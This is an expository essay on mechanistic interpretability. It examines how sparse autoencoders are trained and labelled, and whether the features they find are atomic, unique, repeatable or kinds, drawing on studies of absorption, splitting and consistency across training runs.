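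The triviality theorem doesn't undermine this reply. It guarantees that a perfect mapping exists for someone who already knows everything about the network and the inputs, but not that anyone can learn the mapping from some of the inputs and have it work on the rest. When Sutter and colleagues trained a mapping on the indirect-object task with one set of names and tested it with another, its accuracy was low. They too conclude that generalisation should play a crucial role. Geiger and colleagues cite some positive evidence from Huang and others (2025), who found that variables identified with linear mappings helped to predict whether a model would get unfamiliar versions of a task right, such as a question about prices with the currency changed.

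An ordinary held-out test set is too weak to show that a network implements a higher-level variable. The powerful mappings scored well on new examples of the same type even when the network had random weights, so the test cases have to differ from the training cases in a way the mapping could not have learned. How much they should differ depends on what the researcher wants to predict, and there is no general rule for it.

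Parasite features create another difficulty. A mapping that joins a real gender direction to a real number direction might work on many kinds of new sentences, because both directions are general. A researcher can detect the problem by checking the model's behaviour without intervention, since the model does not write "the woman are". This check fails in the addition case, because a model that carries correctly and a model that adds by some other method give the same answers. The evidence against the carry variable came instead from the map of the plane and from the removal. So a researcher who claims that a network uses a category needs to show that the category predicts what happens when someone swaps its value, when someone removes it, and when the network receives inputs unlike those used to find it.

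## How sparse-feature taxonomies are built

An interchange intervention tests a variable that researchers have already proposed, such as whether the first pair is equal. Nobody could list in advance everything a large language model might represent, so researchers often train a sparse autoencoder to find candidates. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) survey 138 studies of the method and point out that training rewards accurate reconstruction and sparsity, not recovery of the features a network actually contains.

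### Rebuilding an activation

The first step is to run a language model on a large body of text and record its activations at one point in the network. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, recorded 8 billion activations from the 512 neurons of a one-layer language model. In 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* applied the same method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model.

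The autoencoder's encoder turns each activation x into one number per latent:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a list of learned weights, one for each number in the activation, and cᵢ is a learned offset. The result, fᵢ(x), is the activity of latent *i*, and the latent is off when this is zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up directions:

x̂ = b + f₁(x)·d₁ + … + f_F(x)·d_F

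where x̂ is the rebuilt activation, dᵢ is the direction that belongs to latent *i*, F is the number of latents in the dictionary, and b is a learned starting point that is the same for every input. This is the sum from the linear representation hypothesis, with latents in place of the network's own features.

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder and leaves the language model alone. In the version that *Scaling Monosemanticity* used, it minimises the average over all recorded activations of

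‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (f₁(x)·‖d₁‖ + … + f_F(x)·‖d_F‖)

The double bars stand for the length of a vector, so the first term is the squared distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one. The second term penalises activity, and λ sets how much weight sparsity gets relative to accuracy. Without the lengths ‖dᵢ‖, training could lower the penalty by halving a latent's activity and doubling the length of its direction vector, which would leave the rebuilt activation unchanged. Other researchers prevent this by fixing the length of every direction vector at 1, so the penalty is λ times the sum of the activities.

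### One category or two

Suppose an activation is (3, 4), b is zero and λ is 1. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) rebuild it with activities 3 and 4. The single direction (0.6, 0.8), which also has length 1, rebuilds it with activity 5. The reconstruction error is zero either way, but the penalty is 7 for the pair and 5 for the single direction, so training pushes toward the single direction.

A French legal text can be described with two features, one for French and one for legal text, or with a single feature for French legal text. The sparsity penalty determines which of these features count as categories in the taxonomy.

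Training would reach a slightly lower loss by accepting a small error. With the single direction, an activity of w gives a loss of (5 − w)² + w, which is lowest when w is 4.5. This underestimate is called shrinkage, a known side effect of penalising summed activity.

The same dictionary also has to represent every input. Suppose ordinary French text produces the activation (3, 0), English legal text produces (0, 4) and French legal text produces (3, 4). If the dictionary has only two latents, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are a good choice, and the sparsity penalties are 3, 4 and 7 if we ignore shrinkage. Adding a third latent for the combination reduces the penalty for French legal text to 5. A larger dictionary can therefore produce a new category without any change in the network.

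At the other extreme, French and legal text might always occur together in the training data. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), no objective based on reconstruction alone can reliably separate two such features without further assumptions. The network might still use the two features for different purposes.

### Choices that shape the dictionary

The analyst first has to choose where in the network to record, because a dictionary trained at a different point would sort different states. The output of a single layer's neurons shows only what that layer adds to the residual stream. *Scaling Monosemanticity* used the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, partly because it is smaller and so takes less compute to work with, and partly because the researchers expected to find abstract features there.

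Larger dictionaries often split a category into narrower ones. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on the same 512 neurons, and *Scaling Monosemanticity* used dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million. Its examples include a latent for tourist attractions in general from the smallest dictionary and one for the Golden Gate Bridge from the largest. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, note that a large enough dictionary could give every data point its own latent. A dictionary's size can also overstate how many latents are in use. About 65 per cent of the latents in the 34-million dictionary were "dead", meaning that they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, compared with about 2 per cent in the smallest.

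Researchers have to choose λ, because no fact about the network determines it. *Scaling Monosemanticity* set it to 5, after rescaling the activations, because dictionaries that did well on the loss at this value tended to have interpretable latents. The researchers had little confidence that this was the best setting. In all three dictionaries, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variation in the real ones. Up to 35 per cent of the variation may therefore fall outside the taxonomy.

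The training text determines which properties occur together and how often each occurs. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that an autoencoder can't recover a rare concept as reliably as a common one, and that one dictionary can seem better designed than another when it was only trained on more suitable data.

Many researchers inherit all these choices. At least 64 of the 138 studies in the survey used or compared existing dictionaries to describe features, and did not have a new design as their main contribution. If two studies find the same category in the same published dictionary, their agreement is weak evidence that the category doesn't depend on the analyst.

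### Variants of the autoencoder

Newer designs change how latents switch on or what they have to rebuild:

- A TopK autoencoder keeps only the K most active latents for each activation, so membership of a category depends on how active the other latents are.
- BatchTopK shares out a budget of active latents across a batch, so a complicated activation can belong to more categories than a simple one.
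- JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold and turns it off below that, so a weak trace of a property no longer counts as membership.
- Matryoshka training nests small dictionaries inside larger ones and makes each rebuild the activation by itself, which encourages broad categories in the small dictionaries and finer ones in the rest.
- A transcoder reads the input of one component and predicts its output, so its categories describe what the component does with its input.
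- A crosscoder uses one set of latents for several layers, so a category can extend through the network instead of belonging to one layer.

The first three designs also replace the penalty on summed activity. In *Llama Scope* (2024), the TopK loss contains only the reconstruction error, because the limit K already guarantees sparsity. JumpReLU normally adds a penalty on the number of active latents, regardless of how active they are, as in the formula in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). Representing the activation (3, 4) with two directions takes two active latents, while a single direction takes one, so this penalty also favours the single direction, but it causes no shrinkage.

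Developers can combine these designs. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides JumpReLU autoencoders and a type of transcoder for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, which have from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. On its *Gemma Scope* page, Google DeepMind recommends Matryoshka training for finding more useful concepts and transcoders for following multi-step computations.

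The choice of K can greatly affect how many features a TopK autoencoder recovers. Lamsiyah and colleagues report an experiment on artificial data made from 128 known features, in which the autoencoder recovered 98.4 per cent of them when K was 20 but only 23.4 per cent when K was 50. Researchers could detect this failure because they had made the data, but they have no list of true features to check against when they study a real language model.

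The competition between latents also makes TopK categories sensitive to small changes. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) examined five pairs of published TopK autoencoders, each pair covering two layers. Switching off one latent at the earlier layer changed which latents were active at the later layer in 74 to 89 per cent of cases. When this happened, the latents that switched on or off accounted for 73 to 84 per cent of the total squared change in activity. With ordinary ReLU autoencoders, some latent switched on or off in 69 per cent of cases, but such latents accounted for only 5 per cent of the change. The autoencoder's design can therefore affect whether an intervention appears to change which categories are present or only, slightly, how strongly they are present.

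### Writing and scoring labels

Training gives each latent a direction but no label. Because a dictionary can have millions of latents, researchers usually have a language model label them. The model reads the texts on which a latent is most active and writes a short description of what they have in common. A second model then uses this label to predict how active the latent will be on each token of further text. The label's score depends on how well the predictions match the real activity.

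Braun and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo label each latent from five texts, then had GPT-3.5 Turbo predict the latent's activity on a random sample of 20 more. They did this for about 200 latents per autoencoder and called the score an imperfect measure. Because the sample came only from texts that activated the latent most strongly, a label could score well even if it also fitted many texts on which the latent was off.

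*Scaling Monosemanticity* distinguishes two ways a label can fit a latent. The latent is specific if the labelled concept is present whenever the latent is active, and sensitive if the latent is active whenever the concept is present. To measure specificity, the researchers asked Claude 3 Opus to rate how well each of four labels fitted about 1,000 texts that activated its latent. The labels always fitted closely when the latents were strongly active, but less closely when activation was weak. For instance, the Golden Gate Bridge latent seemed to respond weakly to other San Francisco landmarks.

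The researchers chose these four latents because they were easy to interpret, so the ratings don't show how good a typical label is. They also found sensitivity harder to measure than specificity. Someone who wants to use a latent to detect harmful requests needs both, since a latent that is active only on harmful requests may still miss most of them.

### Labels from inputs and labels from outputs

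A label based on activating texts describes when a latent is active, which corresponds to the first of Freiesleben's two conditions for representing a concept, but it doesn't describe what the latent does. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compares such labels with labels based on effects, which it produces by two methods. The first multiplies the latent's direction by the weights that the model uses to score possible next tokens, and gives the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens to the labelling model. This takes little compute, but it skips all the layers between the latent and the output. The second intervenes on the model by fixing the latent at a high value on 32 random snippets of text, and records which tokens' scores change most.

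A label based on the inputs that activate a latent can be very different from one based on how the latent affects the model's output. One latent was active mainly on sentences about business and financial competition, but amplifying it made the model write about war. Gur-Arieh and colleagues concluded that it promotes the idea of war in business and social settings, as in "trade war" or "bidding war".

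They tested each label against both inputs and outputs. For the input test, a language model used the label to write five sentences that should activate the latent and five that should not. The label passed if the first five activated the latent more on average. For the output test, they amplified the latent while the model wrote short texts, and did the same with two random latents. A judge model then had to pick which of the three sets of texts matched the label, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

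Labels based on the texts that activate a latent usually did better on the input test, and labels based on the latent's effects did better on the output test, often by wide margins. Labels that combined all the information generally did best on both. The researchers acknowledge that the output test is noisy and that the input test's pass mark may oversimplify. A label can pass by being roughly right, so passing does not show that the latent has the same effect in every context.

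They also compared the input and output labels by hand for 100 latents in Gemma 2. The labels were similar in 41 per cent of cases. In 23 per cent they described different aspects that made sense together, in another 23 per cent the output label was a more general version of the input label, and in 13 per cent there was no clear relation. The comparison used only labels that had passed both tests, so agreement among all labels may well be lower.

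Output labels can also help identify latents that seem dead only because the text sample contained nothing that activates them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the labels to write prompts, which activated 62 per cent of the supposedly dead latents they tried in the residual stream but only 9 per cent of those in the neuron layers. A single token was often enough to activate a latent.

### Reconstruction and the causal partition

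The standard objective does not depend on what happens when someone sets an activation, so it does not guarantee that the latents will match the causal partition. The two could differ widely if, for example, a formal tone moved an activation by 10 units without affecting whether the model refuses a request, while a harmful request moved it by only 0.5 units, at right angles to the first shift, and made the model refuse.

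With λ at 1, a latent for tone reduces the loss on formal text from 100 to 9.75, so training will produce one. Leaving out harmfulness adds only 0.5² = 0.25 to the loss. With a harmfulness latent of activity w, that amount would be (0.5 − w)² + w = 0.25 + w², which is lowest when w is zero, so the latent stays off. The resulting taxonomy separates formal from informal requests, a distinction that doesn't affect refusal, and groups harmful requests with harmless ones.

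Small changes in real networks can have large effects. Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, nudged activations in random directions and found only a weak correlation between the size of the nudge and the change in the model's prediction error. The effects of equal-sized nudges could differ by up to three orders of magnitude, depending on direction.

However, reconstruction does have some bearing on effects. Olmo and colleagues found that from the fourth layer of GPT-2 onwards, predictions were more sensitive to changes along the differences between real activations than to changes in random directions. Learning how real activations vary should therefore help to find directions that affect predictions. And if reconstruction were perfect, the activities of all the latents together would determine the activation, and so its effects. But a label belongs to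 a single latent, which can be on in many activations that differ in other ways. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) therefore treats the consistency of a latent's effects across contexts as an open question.

Bricken and colleagues deliberately left the latents' effects out of the training objective so that they could later use those effects to check what they had found. If a latent chosen only for reconstruction does what its label suggests, the training objective did not guarantee that agreement.

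### Putting effects into the objective

Braun and colleagues argued that reconstruction is the wrong goal. In their end-to-end autoencoder, the rebuilt activation replaces the real one, and the rest of the model runs as usual. Training minimises the KL divergence between the new output probabilities and the original ones, which is zero when the two sets are identical, plus a sparsity penalty. In the invented example, this objective would reward the autoencoder for representing harmfulness but not tone, at least as far as refusal is concerned.

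Braun and colleagues compared autoencoders in GPT-2 Small that harmed the model's predictions by similar amounts. The standard autoencoder used an average of 69 active latents per token and the end-to-end one used 28, which suggests that many standard latents describe patterns that matter little to the output. But the end-to-end autoencoder changed the activations in later layers much more, so the model may have reached the same answers through different computations. This resembles the dormant pathway that Makelov and colleagues described. Separate end-to-end training runs also produced quite different latents. When Braun and colleagues added a penalty for changing the later layers' activations, these problems largely disappeared, and the autoencoder still used only 37 active latents per token.

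Olmo and colleagues kept the reconstruction loss but changed how the autoencoder selects latents. Their gradient autoencoder is a TopK design that favours latents whose removal would most affect the model's prediction error, according to a linear estimate. These latents had stronger effects on their associated tokens than ordinary TopK latents did, but the estimate used to select them is local and covers only their effect on prediction error.

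Training takes less compute if it accounts for the effect on outputs only at the end. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained autoencoders in the standard way, then used a loss that gave equal weight to reconstruction and output probabilities for the last 25 million tokens. This reduced the harm that reconstruction did to the model's predictions by 20 to 50 per cent. On tests of the latents themselves, some scores rose and others fell. Simple corrections applied after the encoder, which can't change which latents are active, achieved about 60 per cent of the same reduction in harm. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from correcting a shared error, with little change to the categories.

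Transcoders also capture effects, but only the effect of an input on one component's output. Later layers may not use all of that output, just as they may not use all of an activation.

All these objectives use the effects of activations that arise from the training text, or close estimates of them. Even end-to-end training checks only that the latents together preserve the output, not what happens when someone sets one latent and leaves the others alone. Suppose again that French and legal text always occur together, and that later layers use the French feature to choose a reply's language and the legal feature to choose its style. The single direction (0.6, 0.8) would then preserve every output. But amplifying it to get a reply in French would also give the reply a legal style.

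## Whether sparse features are atomic, unique and repeatable

An autoencoder may represent French legal text with one latent or two, depending on its training. Some researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would still find the network's own list of features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call the units on such a list canonical, meaning that the list is unique and complete and its members are atomic.

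A latent is atomic if it does not break down into simpler features. A dictionary is unique if no other equally good dictionary divides the same activations differently. It is repeatable if retraining from a different random starting point gives the same latents. Repeatability is weaker than uniqueness, because a method can produce the same dictionary every time even when other dictionaries are equally good.

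Uniqueness and repeatability help show whether a category depends on one analyst's choices. The clearest example is the random starting point of training, since nobody has a reason to prefer one to another. Atomicity matters mainly for intervention, since either part of a compound latent can activate it, and the parts may have different effects. Completeness matters less for whether features are kinds, because an incomplete list may still describe its entries correctly. None of these properties guarantees that a latent predicts new cases or has the same effect in every context.

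### Colours and shapes

Suppose a network sees red and blue circles and squares, and represents each object by adding a colour direction to a shape direction. The four directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. A dictionary can have one latent for each property (red, blue, circle and square) or one for each object, and it needs four latents either way.

For a blue square, the property code has two active latents with activity 1 each, so the penalty on summed activity is 2. The object code has one active latent, whose direction lies halfway between blue and square. Its activity is √2, so the penalty is about 1.41. The penalty therefore favours the object code, even if the next layer uses colour and shape separately.

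Leask and colleagues' version has three colours and three shapes. A dictionary needs six latents to code each property separately, or nine to code each combination of colour and shape as an object. With ten colours and ten shapes, the numbers are 20 and 100. Coding by property needs a smaller dictionary, but coding by object uses fewer active latents, so larger dictionaries will tend to contain more combinations.

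The two codes also generalise differently. Suppose the training data contained no blue squares, so the object code has only three latents. A network that computes with properties can handle its first blue square correctly, but the object code can at best turn on "red square" and "blue circle" at half their usual activity, which misses half of the activation's squared length. An analyst who trusted the labels would think the input contained two objects, neither of them a blue square. On familiar inputs, the object latents are still useful because they divide the inputs into cases an engineer can test one at a time.

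### Adding latents and taking them apart

Leask and colleagues tested what a larger dictionary adds by moving latents from one autoencoder into another, which they call stitching. They used eight autoencoders for GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two for Gemma 2. If adding a latent to a smaller dictionary reduces the reconstruction error, the latent supplies information that the dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the latent duplicates information already in the dictionary and should replace an old latent.

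Testing every combination would have taken too much computing, so they sorted latents by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In GPT-2, they classed a latent as new if its similarity to every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. Of the 1,536 latents in one dictionary, 657 were new compared with the dictionary of 768. One of these was active on the phrase "make sure". The smaller dictionary's average error was 3.29 where this latent was active and 2.70 elsewhere. The gap was narrower for the larger dictionary, at 2.52 and 2.23. So the smaller dictionary was incomplete, but some latents in the larger dictionaries resembled several of the smaller dictionary's latents at once, as "blue square" resembles both "blue" and "square".

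Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a first to see whether such latents were compounds. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 latents, about four of which were active for each direction. It broke down a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, German, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. When a language model was given the labels of a latent's parts and asked to pick that latent from five options, it was right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of about the same size.

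This is good evidence that the directions share components, but weaker evidence that the network builds "Einstein" out of them. The parts accounted for only 55 per cent of the variation in the directions, and related concepts could have similar directions even if the network represents each as a unit. A more direct test would remove the "scientist" part of the latent and check that the model loses only what depends on Einstein's being a scientist. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist. They conclude that no single dictionary size is right for every task, so researchers should choose one to suit theirs.

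### Categories with silent exceptions

As dictionaries grow, a broad category can also change in a more troublesome way, through feature absorption. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this from feature splitting, in which narrower latents divide a category's members among themselves. For example, one dictionary for Gemma 2 had a latent for tokens starting with a lower-case L and another for tokens starting with a capital L. Chanin and colleagues do not think splitting is necessarily a problem, since an analyst who wants every L can combine the two latents.

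In absorption, the broad latent remains but has exceptions. Another Gemma 2 dictionary had a latent that seemed to mean "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines the share of its activations that fall on words starting with S and the share of such words that activate it, was 0.81 out of a possible 1. Yet it did not activate on the word "short", although the model can spell "short". A second latent, for the word "short" itself, activated instead, and its direction included a small component of the "starts with S" direction. This latent was about five times as active as the broad one usually was, so it contributed a similar amount of "S". Ablating it affected the model's choice of first letter much more than ablating any other latent. After the researchers removed the "S" component from its direction, ablating it no longer had a significant effect.

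This happens for the same reason as with the blue square, because "short" never occurs without "starts with S" and activating one combined latent is sparser than activating two. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this on artificial data with four known features and a dictionary of four latents. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one feature occurred only in the presence of another, the latent for the broader feature stayed off whenever the narrower one was active. They also found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones.

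The latent's actual category is therefore "starts with S, except for 'short' and perhaps some other words". An analyst who checks the label only against texts that activate the latent will miss the exceptions, because the latent is off for those words. Interventions fail on the same words. Ablating the latent to remove first-letter information from the model has no effect on "short", where the latent is already at zero.

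### A defence of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) that these results are compatible with a fixed set of atoms. They assume that each activation is a sum of a few features from a long list, and that the activation determines how strongly each feature is present. They prove that if every combination of features occurs, with enough variety in their strengths, no other well-behaved dictionary can rebuild every activation exactly with fewer active latents. A smaller dictionary would need at least twice as many active latents.

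In the example of colours and shapes, the object code halves the number of active latents only because every property has a strength of exactly 1. If blueness and squareness varied independently, a single "blue square" latent could not represent both strengths. With blue at 1 and square at 0.5, for instance, it would miss a tenth of the activation's squared length. So whether training finds properties or objects depends partly on how the network's features vary, which researchers can't determine from the dictionary.

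Peng and colleagues also prove that a dictionary too small to hold all the atoms should still recover the most common ones if its sparsity is set suitably. This implies that many latents in small dictionaries should reappear in all larger ones. They tested the prediction on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. About 70 per cent of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 latents had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 latents. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 per cent of their directions. For principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions along which data vary most, the median overlap was 1 per cent.

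The theory also predicts that broad categories lost through splitting will return in larger dictionaries. A latent for words starting with "a" did become less accurate as dictionaries grew, then more accurate again in the largest. This drop in accuracy disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use as many active latents as the largest one, which suggests that too strict a limit on active latents had caused it. Chanin and colleagues, by contrast, found that changing size or sparsity was not enough to remove absorption. They studied models that write text, and results for embedding models may not carry over to these. In Peng and colleagues' results, about 30 per cent of the small dictionaries' directions also had no lasting match, and a match in direction does not establish what the latent does.

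### Training again from a different start

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared autoencoders that differed only in the random numbers used to set their initial weights. They paired the latents of two autoencoders to maximise overall similarity, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. The autoencoders shared 42 per cent of their latents for a model with 160 million parameters, using dictionaries of about 33,000 latents, and 30 per cent for Llama 3 8B, using dictionaries of about 131,000.

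The share of latents that appeared in only one autoencoder fell slowly as more were trained, and was still about 35 per cent with nine. Some of these latents had accurate labels, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of Supreme Court cases, so a single training run can miss categories that an analyst would want. Paulo and Belrose infer that a dictionary is a useful way to divide activation space, not a universal list of what the model uses. They also found more agreement among autoencoders that penalise summed activity than among TopK autoencoders.

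In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and looked for close matches to one autoencoder's directions in the other 95. Of that autoencoder's latents, 52.2 per cent reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the runs, while 9.8 per cent reappeared in at most 5 per cent. The average latent had a match in about three-quarters of the runs. This is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but Gerasimov and colleagues used a smaller dictionary and did not require the encoder weights to match.

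Removing the latents that rarely reappeared across runs did less damage to reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable ones, a ratio chosen to account for how often each group was active. The unstable latents' labels more often described fragments of words. Still, the directions found in one run lay in much the same region of activation space as those found in another, so these latents were not simply noise.

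Gerasimov and colleagues showed how this can happen using artificial data made from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but a latent for one of the 20 had only about a 25 per cent chance of reappearing. The runs found the same plane but divided it along different directions. In GPT-2 the region common to the runs is far larger, by one measure about 60 per cent of the available dimensions, so finding it again is less impressive. Gerasimov and colleagues accept that some unstable latents may have another cause.

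They also repeated the training on a GPT-2 with random weights. Labels for these latents could still score well, but few of the latents reappeared from run to run, so checking repeatability revealed a failure that was not visible in the label scores.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue that agreement between training runs should be a standard measure of quality. They propose measuring it by pairing the latents of two dictionaries and averaging the cosine similarity of the pairs. TopK autoencoders scored about 0.80 on language-model activations, which they regard as evidence that consistency is achievable. But the average can hide a lot of disagreement. If 70 per cent of pairs had a similarity of 0.98 and the rest only 0.38, the score would still be 0.80.

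The theoretical argument is that a TopK autoencoder must find a unique dictionary if it reconstructs the data perfectly, the data are varied enough, and different sparse combinations of latents always give different activations. On artificial data with 16 features, TopK autoencoders recovered the true directions with an average similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for standard ones. In real models, however, TopK was the less repeatable design. A likely reason is that the artificial test used the right number of latents and the right K, which nobody knows for a language model.

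Repeatability alone does not establish that a feature is a kind. Principal component analysis gives the same directions on every run with the same data, but those directions mostly changed when Peng and colleagues changed the data. Absorption could also recur in every run, because the sparsity penalty favors it.

### Features that need more than one direction

When autoencoders divide a plane in different ways, the plane itself may be the feature. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) defines a multi-dimensional feature as reducible if rotating and shifting it can separate it into parts that vary independently or that never occur together. Latitude and longitude might be parts that vary independently, and dog breeds might be parts that never occur together. A feature that can't be separated this way is irreducible, and therefore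 atomic in one sense, even though it takes several directions to describe.

Engels and colleagues searched for such features by grouping latents with similar directions and examining what each group could reconstruct. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, they found groups in which the days of the week lay in order around a circle, and other groups in which the months did. A circle is convenient for calendar sums because, if each day is a seventh of a turn from the next, adding three days means turning by about 154 degrees, which takes Saturday to Tuesday. A set of latents labelled "Monday", "Tuesday" and so on leaves out this order, which lies in the angles between their directions.

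They then asked models questions such as which day is two days from Monday. Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 right and Llama 3 8B got 29, and both did much better on months. To test whether the models used the circle, they moved the representation of the starting day to another day's place on the circle and set the rest of that activation to its average. In the early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. They also tried other positions in the plane, and Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle.

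The circle supports intervention, probably better than a single "Monday" latent would, because an experimenter can set it to any day and predict the answer. But a model can have a circle without using it to answer the questions. GPT-2 has one too, and it answered only 8 of the 49 questions correctly, about as many as guessing would give. Engels and colleagues found few other interpretable examples, and they do not know whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

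### Different inputs, similar effects

In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) start instead from what a dictionary is for. They want its latents to be "atomic interpretable units" to which an analyst can assign responsibility for an output. Ideally, latents and concepts correspond one to one. From this they derive five requirements: latents should not duplicate one another, should cover all the relevant concepts, should each respond to one concept, should not be dead, and should be active only a few at a time. "Atomic" here means that the analyst does not divide the unit further for the purpose at hand, so a unit can be atomic at one level of detail and compound at another. Zhang and Wang say that meeting the requirements is necessary but not sufficient for causal use.

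An evaluation of more than 600 autoencoders focused particularly on dominant latents, those that account for most of the activity. A language model read a latent's label and ranked three texts by how active the latent would be on each. It got the order exactly right 61.8 per cent of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents, compared with 64.1 per cent for the others. The gap is small and did not appear clearly in every design, but it counts against the hope that dominant latents would be the easiest to label. Dominant latents also had more near-duplicates.

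One pair of latents in a small Pythia model illustrates what Zhang and Wang call feature sharding. One was active on "the", and the other on possessives such as "my" and "whose". They were rarely active together, so someone labelling them by their inputs would treat them as different categories. But their directions were similar, with a cosine of 0.74, and adding either one where both were inactive raised the model's score for the word "aim" by a similar amount. The distinction between them is real for predicting activity but unnecessary for that intervention, just as scarlet and crimson are interchangeable to Sophie the pigeon.

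### From "not unique" to "not kinds"

Even if autoencoders give no unique list of atomic features, the features may still be kinds. Ruling this out requires assuming that the world allows only one correct set of categories, which pluralists about kinds reject. Chemists group carbon-14 with carbon-12 when they study bonding, but with nitrogen-14 when they sort atoms by mass number. These categories cut across each other, and carbon-14 is also nested within carbon. Kinds don't have to be atomic either, since water is a kind although its molecules have parts.

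The inference also applies a finding about a whole dictionary to each of its latents. About half of the latents that Gerasimov and colleagues studied reappeared in nearly every run. The instability of the others is no reason to reject these stable latents, though they still have to pass the remaining tests.

The pluralist reply is partly right, but it could be used to justify almost any taxonomy unless there is a way to tell useful variety from arbitrary choice. Chemists have a reason to classify atoms by both element and mass number, because they can say which predictions depend on each. An analyst can similarly justify separate latents for capital and lower-case L, because the distinction matters for some tasks and the two groups together make up the original category. There is no comparable reason for a "starts with S" latent to leave out "short". The training penalty causes that exception,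 which is no use to anyone studying first letters. Differences between random starting points also lack such a reason, so pluralism is not grounds for accepting an individual latent that appears in only one run.

An appeal to plurality may still defend the dictionary that contains that latent, if the differences between runs are like those between the surveyors' grids. Two grids give a tree different coordinates but the same distance from the house. Similarly, two dictionaries could describe an activation with different latents and yet lead to the same predictions about what would happen if someone changed it. Researchers could check this by making the same change to an activation, describing the change in each dictionary's terms, and comparing the predicted effects. If the predictions match each other and the actual effects, the dictionaries are two notations for one structure, and the kind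 is whatever they have in common, such as a plane or a circle. If the predictions differ, at least one dictionary misdescribes the network, and an appeal to plurality cannot defend it.

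## Whether feature labels say more than a generic description

Gerasimov and colleagues found that labels for the latents of a GPT-2 with random weights could still score well, although that network had learned nothing. A good score therefore means little without a comparison. A horoscope that reads "you sometimes doubt your decisions" is accurate about most people, so it doesn't help tell one person from another. A label is similarly generic if it would fit something else about as well as it fits its own latent. The comparison might be with a latent from a random network, a latent from a dictionary that never learned its directions, or many other latents in the same dictionary.

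A label can be precise and still generic. For example, if a random network also yields a latent for "the word 'watermelon'", that label describes the input text rather than anything the network learned.

### Three ways a label can fail

A label can be too broad and still score well on a common test. Suppose a latent is active only on weights, such as "40 kg", and an analyst labels it "measurements". In the test, a language model is given 100 texts, half of which activate the latent, and uses the label to pick out that half. If the other 50 texts are random, perhaps five of them mention some other measurement, so the model gets 95 right. If those 50 were all about lengths and volumes, the label would fit every text, and the model would get only 50 right, the same as guessing.

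Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write texts meant to activate a given latent. The texts activated the latent less often when the prompt also included an automatically written label. They believe this was because some labels were too general and imprecise.

A label can also fit inputs on which the latent stays off. Such a latent has low sensitivity, like the "starts with S" latent that did not activate on "short".

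Finally, a label may fit only the strongest activations, as seemed to happen with Claude 3 Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge latent. If a latent is active on 1,000 tokens and its label fits only the top 50, the label is wrong for 95 per cent of them. The analyst could add a threshold to the label, but the category would then include only tokens on which the latent is strongly active, and would no longer support a claim about what happens whenever the latent is active.

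### How often latents miss cases

Tian and colleagues measured sensitivity without using labels. For each latent, they collected 15 short texts that activated it, ten of them from the top of its activation range. A language model then wrote ten new, similar texts. For a latent that is active on mentions of watermelon, for example, the model would write new sentences about watermelon. The latent's sensitivity was the share of the new texts that activated it.

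They applied this to a dictionary of about a million latents for Gemma 2. Most of the latents they tested did well. But of 1,347 latents whose labels scored at least 0.9 on a standard test, 82 (6 per cent) were active on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. The correlation between label score and sensitivity was only 0.24.

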